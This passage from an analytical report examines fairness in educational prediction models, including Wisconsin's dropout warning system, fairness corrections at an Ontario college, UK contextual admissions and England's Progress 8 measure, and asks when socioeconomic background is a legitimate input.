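The choice of condition can therefore decide the verdict. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* acknowledges that its condition was chosen arbitrarily, for lack of access to legal or subject experts.

For the Canary data, Calegari used the index of economic, social and cultural status as the protected attribute. Conditioning on mother's education raised the share of fair classifiers from 84% to 91%, and conditioning on father's education raised it to 93%. But parental education is normally part of such an index. In her worked example, only 8 of the 2,688 students above the average on the index had mothers below the highest level of education, so there were almost no such students to compare at the lower levels. In the same example, the model predicts good mathematics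 scores for 58% of the advantaged students and 67% of the disadvantaged students. This contradicts the pattern in Marrero and colleagues' results, and an error in coding the index could explain it.

AEQUITAS presents residualisation and conditioning on study time as parts of one approach, but they rest on different answers to Barry's objection. Residualisation follows Roemer and removes the effect of a crowded home on how long a child studies. Conditioning on study time follows Barry and compares Nadia only with other children who study six hours. If crowded homes reduce children's study time by three hours a week, the audit treats the resulting gap as explained.

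### What the residual contains

Nothing in the Canary equations measures effort, which is the strongest reason to doubt the "effort" prediction. The term v is whatever the listed circumstances don't predict. Marrero and colleagues acknowledge that it includes circumstances they didn't observe, and say they call it "effort" to simplify the notation.

Their list omits crowding. Two children can have equally educated parents and as many books at home, while one shares a bedroom with three brothers. If she scores lower as a result, her v is lower, and the model counts this as less effort. The same happens to a child who had a fever on test day or guessed badly on the last five questions. Jusot and colleagues' equation for health includes direct measures of lifestyle, and they suggest interpreting what lifestyle and circumstances don't explain as luck.

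Economists often treat the share of inequality due to measured circumstances as a minimum, since measuring more circumstances could only raise it. Roemer and Trannoy also cite an attempt to find the maximum, which treated every constant characteristic of a worker as a circumstance. For wage inequality among American men, the minimum was 10% and the maximum 95%. If the range for third-grade scores is similarly wide, v could be mostly effort or contain hardly any.

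Even the minimum is uncertain. Ackermans (2022), in *Causal bias in measures of inequality of opportunity*, argues that the standard method can err in both directions because it measures correlations, while the theory concerns causes. Suppose children of graduates practise more, for reasons that society regards as their own. If the data don't include practice, the regression attributes its effect to the parents' education, and residualisation removes an effect that should stay under the theory.

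A more accurate name for v would be "score compared with children in similar recorded circumstances". The measure could help a teacher notice that Inés is doing well for a child with few advantages, but it doesn't justify telling a child with a low v, or her parents, that she isn't trying.

### Measuring effort directly

Roy and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, measure effort itself, using weekly working hours. They trained a model to predict which American adults earn more than $50,000, with a constraint meant to treat men and women in the same occupation alike. The model still predicted a high income for about 86% of women in the top 5% for capital gains, which the researchers use as a sign of wealth, and for 22% of other women. Among women who worked longer than average hours, the figure was 35%. Their proposed standard gives people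 without wealth the same overall chance of a favourable prediction as everyone else, with extra weight for those who work more hours.

They add that working hours are only an example and that the right measure of effort depends on policy. Roemer and Trannoy explain that hours are a good measure for the self-employed but can mislead for employees, who may work part-time because their employer offers nothing more. Study time can mislead in the same way when a child has to look after her brothers.

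Improvement over time is another possible measure of effort. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) bases its measure on how a person's features change, and reports an experiment in which people judging fairness gave more weight to the direction of change than to the total. By this standard, a student who rises from 45 to 55 has made more effort than one who stays at 60. But family background affects improvement too, because parents can hire a tutor after a bad result. Some improvement is also due to chance, since students who had an unusually bad day at the first test tend to do better at the second.

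Roemer and Trannoy write that factors outside a young child's control may explain why she is lazy at school. They argue that if nature and upbringing account for everything a child does before the age of consent, her school achievements up to that age are a circumstance. No part of an eight-year-old's mathematics score would then count as effort. Marrero and colleagues' v would be another circumstance, and a model that used only effort would have to predict the same sixth-grade score for every child.

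The distinction is easier to apply to adults. Roemer and Trannoy would credit an 18-year-old with exceptional effort if she had poor school results but got into college by taking catch-up courses. They would still count her earlier grades and her parents' view that college had little value as circumstances.

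## How the purpose of a prediction changes which inputs are legitimate

The model in an earlier example predicted 4 marks less for a pupil whose parents had no degree than for a graduate's child with the same earlier results. The lower prediction kept her out of an advanced maths class but would have got her tutoring. A government might also judge the school by subtracting each pupil's predicted mark from her actual one, which would give the school 4 extra marks of credit for teaching her. The model, its features and its accuracy are the same in all three cases, so whether family background is a legitimate input depends on what the prediction is for.

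Baker and colleagues describe two possible uses of a model that forecasts which students will become involved in school violence and gives some groups higher scores for economic or historical reasons. If the school watches high-scoring students more closely, it treats peaceful students in those groups unfairly. If it offers high-scoring students after-school activities, students in the other groups miss out. Baker and colleagues consider background features less risky when the student makes the final choice, as when a program suggests that a first-generation student apply to a college with a good record of helping such students graduate. Recommendations can still steer people, however, and some colleges have asked recommendation systems not to advertise them to certain underrepresented groups.

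### What individual scores added in Wisconsin

Offering support is the easiest use of a prediction to defend, because a student who gets help she didn't need usually loses little. But a state may be able to direct help to poor students without scoring them individually.

Perdomo and colleagues trained two models on data from about 160,000 Wisconsin eighth-graders and tested them on another 40,000. One model used individual features, such as attendance and test scores, along with facts about the student's school and district, such as average maths scores and median income. The other used only the school and district facts. The researchers compared the 11% of students whom each model rated least likely to graduate on time, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk. Of the students chosen using individual features, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen from school and district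 data alone.

Each group contained about 4,400 students, so using individual features identified about 1,720 students who would not graduate on time, and using school and district data identified about 1,410. Roughly 4,000 students in the test data did not graduate on time, so recall was about 43% with individual features and 35% with school and district data.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. This holds if help raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, which would produce 220 more graduates from either group. If help instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate, it produces about 215 more graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. However, students chosen from school and district data had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. Wisconsin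 can't settle the question from its own records because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, nobody systematically recorded what schools did for the students DEWS flagged.

School and district data work well in Wisconsin because its districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma, and over 90% of the students in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data from whole schools or districts is also "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can give a school smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't do for one student. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in places with a different geography, such as New York City.

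This approach uses SES without labeling any child, but it misses struggling students in prosperous districts. The individual model gave about 10% of the students in the test data less than a 90% chance of graduating on time even though they were outside the group chosen from school and district data. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff probably have more time for them. A state could also send money to poor districts and let every school use attendance and grades to find struggling students. In Wisconsin, however, individual features predicted graduation only weakly within a school.

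### Whether flags help or stigmatise

The evidence that flags raise graduation rates is weak. In Wisconsin, the estimated benefit of a high-risk label was 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero. The estimate for a moderate-risk label, compared with a low-risk one, was 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with a system, but the systems had no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions.

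Flags can also hurt the students they are meant to help. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee, objected to listing children as high risk: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black former students write that the label does nothing to motivate struggling students. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction stigmatises students and reproduces injustice however accurate it is.

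The Wisconsin estimate provides some evidence on this because it includes both the benefits and any harm of a high-risk label. Since the lower end of the interval is −2, a large net harm to graduation is unlikely for students near the threshold. The estimate doesn't cover students far below the threshold, and a label can humiliate someone who graduates anyway.

A teacher who sees "low income" listed as a reason for a flag may expect less of the student and so help make the prediction come true. When the purpose is support, SES is therefore easiest to justify for deciding how much money a school gets or which students hear about a hardship fund, and harder to justify as a reason shown to a teacher next to a student's name. Failing grades or frequent absences should also be enough to get a student help, even if her family background lowers her predicted risk.

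### Six corrections at an Ontario college

A college that buys its early-warning system may be unable to change the model's features. *Fairness Theatre* examines what such a college can do by adjusting the predictions afterwards. The researchers used 168,550 records from a public college in Ontario to build a replica of the kind of model the college had bought. The replica predicted at enrolment whether each student would complete the program in the allowed time, and its 46 features included funding source and first-generation status. The researchers then applied six published corrections to its predictions, one attribute at a time.

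The table gives results by residency for 42,138 students whose records the researchers kept out of training. The college flags a student if the model predicts she won't succeed.

| Correction | Domestic students flagged | Recall, domestic | International students flagged | Recall, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 8% | 44% |
| One new threshold for everyone (GetFair) | 21% | 50% | 8% | 44% |
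| Separate recalibration for each group (decoupled classifiers) | 24% | 56% | 8% | 44% |
| Changing borderline predictions (reject option) | 29% | 62% | 8% | 42% |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" (MBS) | 24% | 56% | 9% | 45% |
| Replacing predictions that seem to depend on group (bias mitigation) | 24% | 56% | 4% | 23% |
| Separate thresholds that flag about half of each group (GBCP) | 53% | 84% | 56% | 91% |

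Three corrections changed little. The bias mitigation method nearly halved recall for international students, because the researchers' version treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and gave its members more predictions of success. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. All 706 predictions that the method changed for international students took a student off the list for help.

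*Fairness Theatre* attributes this failure to using group size as a sign of disadvantage. Another problem is treating a prediction of success as a benefit. It is a benefit when a university is choosing applicants, but in an early-warning system it means that nobody contacts the student. When the researchers reran the reject option method with domestic students as the disadvantaged group, the gap in predicted success narrowed from 16 percentage points to 9, but the share of unsuccessful domestic students whom the college would miss rose from 44% to 50%. A correction designed for selection can therefore hurt the group it favours when a college uses it to decide whom to support.

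MBS had a similar effect with gender. Before it was applied, the model identified successful women slightly better than successful men. MBS closed that gap by predicting success for almost everyone, which reduced recall for unsuccessful students from 44% to 16% among women and from 59% to 27% among men.

GBCP raised recall mainly by flagging far more students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, it would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. That would be too many for a list meant for personal meetings, but it might be acceptable if the help were an email about tutoring.

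The study couldn't test how any of this affected poorer students. Only 47% of records included first-generation status, and the funding categories contained little information beyond residency. The model therefore used features related to SES that nobody could use to audit it. Its label is also a poor guide to what help a student needs, because it treats academic failure, transfer to another college and leaving for lack of money as the same outcome. The exact percentages may differ in a live system, but any method that treats predicted success as a benefit will have the same problem when the goal is to provide support.

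### Reading a grade in context

In selection, a low forecast takes away an opportunity. Baker and colleagues imagine a master's programme that admits only applicants whom a model expects to succeed. If students from a poor group have done worse for economic reasons, a model that uses group membership will keep rejecting applicants from that group. Mistakes are also harder to discover than when predictions are used to offer support, because a university never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The next year's training data will therefore lack the successes that would have corrected the model.

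British universities often use the same facts in applicants' favour. Under contextual admissions, they consider an applicant's grades together with her circumstances, such as a school with weak results, a neighbourhood from which few people go to university, eligibility for free school meals, or time in care. Some universities only give such applicants extra consideration. Others make a reduced offer, often one or two A-level grades below the standard one, so an applicant might still need ABB for a course that normally requires AAA.

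One argument for this is that the same grade is better evidence of ability if the applicant had less help. The coached and uncoached applicants earlier in this report had identical test scores, but the uncoached one could expect a better final mark. In symbols,

predicted degree result = a × grades + b × disadvantage.

If b is positive, disadvantaged students do better at university than others with the same grades, so an accurate forecast is higher for them. If b is negative, they do worse and the forecast is lower.

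Different measures of socioeconomic status can predict degree results in opposite directions, even among students with the same school grades. A 2014 analysis by the Higher Education Funding Council for England covered students who had started degrees in 2007–08. Among students with the same A-level grades, those from state schools tended to get better degrees than those from private schools, but those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods tended to get worse degrees than those from advantaged ones. A university that cared only about accurate forecasts would therefore raise its prediction for an applicant from a state school and lower it for an applicant from a disadvantaged neighbourhood.

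Contextual admissions therefore can't rest on prediction alone. A university that makes a lower offer to someone from a poor neighbourhood needs another reason, for example that she has achieved more relative to her opportunities, or that the university could remove some of the later disadvantage with a bursary. Both are reasonable grounds, but the university should state them openly instead of claiming that every contextual offer goes to a stronger student.

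These comparisons cover all students from certain schools or areas, most of whom met the standard entry requirements. There is less evidence on students admitted through reduced offers. *Admissions in Context*, published in 2017 by the Sutton Trust, an education charity, compared leading universities that made more use of contextual information with those that made less. The universities that used it more did not have markedly higher dropout rates or worse degree results. However, students with reduced offers could do worse without changing a whole university's average much. A better test would follow those students individually and measure whether they complete their degrees at an acceptable rate, rather than whether they match classmates admitted with higher grades.

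Contextual admissions also depend on correctly identifying disadvantaged applicants. Neighbourhood measures miss many poor families, so family-level evidence such as free school meals is preferable where universities can check it. In the United States, universities must consider the legal risk that officials will treat such measures as a stand-in for race.

### England's measure of school progress

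Governments use predictions as a benchmark when they judge schools. England introduced the Progress 8 measure in 2016. It takes each pupil's results across eight subjects at 16 and subtracts the national average for pupils who had similar test scores at the end of primary school. A school's score is the average of these differences. A score of −0.5 means its pupils got half a grade less per subject than similar pupils nationally. A school fell short of the government's minimum standard, and faced closer scrutiny, if its score was below −0.5 and significantly below zero. The highest-scoring schools could skip a year of routine inspections.

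Progress 8 doesn't adjust for family background. Leckie and Goldstein (2019), in *The importance of adjusting for pupil background in school value-added models*, recalculated the 2016 scores for 3,098 schools and about 503,000 pupils. Pupils who had been eligible for free school meals in the previous six years scored 0.43 grades lower per subject than other pupils on the unadjusted measure. If that gap is the same in every school, and two schools teach equally well but 60% of pupils in one and 10% in the other have been eligible, their scores will differ by 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.22 grades, which is more than half the standard deviation between schools.

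Leckie and Goldstein's adjusted measure accounts for free school meals and neighbourhood deprivation, along with age, gender, ethnicity, first language and special educational needs. With these adjustments, the number of schools below the minimum standard fell from 303 to 196, and 574 schools (19%) moved at least 500 places in the national ranking. The average for England's selective grammar schools, which teach few poor pupils, fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

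These changes aren't all due to SES. The average score of London schools fell from 0.19 to 0.09 because they teach many pupils from ethnic groups that make rapid progress nationally. Adjusting for poverty alone would have raised their scores, because they also have many poor pupils.

Supporters of adjustment argue that a government shouldn't punish schools for the pupils they admit. Leckie and Goldstein warn that unadjusted scores may discourage good teachers from working in poor areas and encourage schools to avoid or exclude pupils likely to lower the average. When the government abandoned an earlier adjusted measure, it argued that adjustment entrenches low aspirations for poor pupils. Schools Week reports that critics also worry about which factors an adjusted measure would include.

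Leckie and Goldstein reply that the government is inconsistent, because if adjusting for poverty lowers expectations of poor pupils, adjusting for primary school results must also lower expectations of pupils who did badly in primary school. This is only a partial answer, since primary results measure what pupils knew before secondary school, whereas secondary schools may be partly responsible for the gap that opens afterwards between poor pupils and others.

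By construction, average adjusted progress is zero for every group, including pupils on free school meals, so the adjusted measure can't show that schools across the country are failing poor pupils. It can also overrate particular schools. Suppose poverty has no effect on progress, but all poor pupils attend badly run schools that lower their progress by 0.4 grades. The calculation would attribute the 0.4 to poverty and rate those schools as average. Comparing poor and richer pupils within the same schools would reduce this problem.

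Leckie and Goldstein recommend publishing both measures side by side, since schools, government and society share responsibility for the gap. The University of Bristol's *The Government's Progress 8 school performance measure* adds that ministers and inspectors should place far less emphasis on Progress 8. Publishing both is sensible because the adjusted score is a fairer way to compare schools, while the unadjusted gap shows how far poor pupils have fallen behind.

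A school's benchmark is not a target for an individual pupil. A benchmark 0.4 grades lower may be fair to a school with many poor pupils, but a teacher who uses it to lower one girl's target is giving her less to aim for because of her family background. England's 2020 grading algorithm had a related flaw because it used schools' past results in deciding individual pupils' grades.

The government is reconsidering how it judges schools. *Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices* (Booth, 2026) reports that the government delayed a decision on sweeping reforms to Progress 8 that it had promised by summer 2026. *How schools will be measured under DfE reforms* (Tes, 2026) reports that the government set out its plans for holding schools to account on 30 November. The dispute over background will arise for any measure that compares pupils' progress between schools.

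### One feature in three uses

PISA uses home internet access as part of its measure of SES. In most trials, home internet access had little or no effect on grades, but it can still be a legitimate input for some purposes.

When the purpose is support, a school may use data on home internet access, mainly to choose what help to offer. A student who says she has no connection can get one, or printed materials, whatever her predicted mark. Knowing who has access also helps staff interpret low activity on a learning platform. If the school includes access in a risk score, students who have internet at home must still be able to get help if their attendance or grades are poor.

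When selecting students, a school should not lower a student's predicted success because she has no internet at home. That would deny her a place because of something her family lacks, and the trials give little reason to think lacking it makes her less able. A school could fairly use information about home internet access to correct misleading evidence, as with Ben, who studied mostly offline. But a model trained on past marks would combine that correction with a penalty for other disadvantages of poverty. Leaving platform activity out of the selection model is simpler. Reduced-grade offers for applicants without internet would also be hard to police, because universities can't easily check who has it.

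When judging schools, adjusting for pupils' lack of internet access is a bad choice because schools can change it. Suppose a quarter of a school's pupils have no internet, and the benchmark expects 0.2 grades less from each of them. If the school connects them all and their results stay the same, its benchmark rises by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 grades and its adjusted score falls by the same amount, so the government would be penalising the school for helping. Family income is a better basis for adjustment because a school has little influence over it.

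| Use | Verdict on home internet | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating support | Allow, mainly to choose the type of help | The school can provide a connection, and a mistake costs little |
| Selecting students | Exclude as a predictor of success | It would cost a student a place because of her family's circumstances |
| Judging schools | Leave out and adjust for family income | Schools that connected their pupils could lose credit |

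### When a support score becomes a selection score

The strongest practical objection to judging features by their use is that the use can change. A school might build a risk score to decide who is offered tutoring, then use it to select students for an advanced class. Suppose the score starts at 15 percentage points and adds 2 for each week of absence and 6 for low income. If two students have each missed four weeks and only one has a low income, she scores 29 and the other scores 23. With a cut-off of 25, only the poorer student gets tutoring. If the school later admits only students below 25 to the advanced class, she is excluded because of the 6 points added for low income.

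European data protection law helps somewhat, because organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. But a school could argue that tutoring and class placement are compatible because both are part of teaching. The law also doesn't help staff disregard a student's score they remember when they decide who gets a place.

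A school can make misuse harder by keeping income separate from the risk score and using it only to offer financial help, deleting old scores at the end of the year, and requiring a new model and audit for any new decision. Removing the 6 points afterwards is easy in this example, but not when hundreds of decision trees have combined income with other features. A college in the same position as the one in Ontario can't change the company's model, so it would have to settle permitted uses in the contract before buying.

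The objection raises the standard for including SES in a support system, but doesn't make it illegitimate in every case. Where a model already has attendance and recent grades, Yu's and Cohausz's comparisons suggest that background features add almost nothing to accuracy, so even a small risk of later misuse is a good reason to leave them out. The case for including SES is stronger at enrolment, when a university has little other information, or when the purpose is to decide who needs money.
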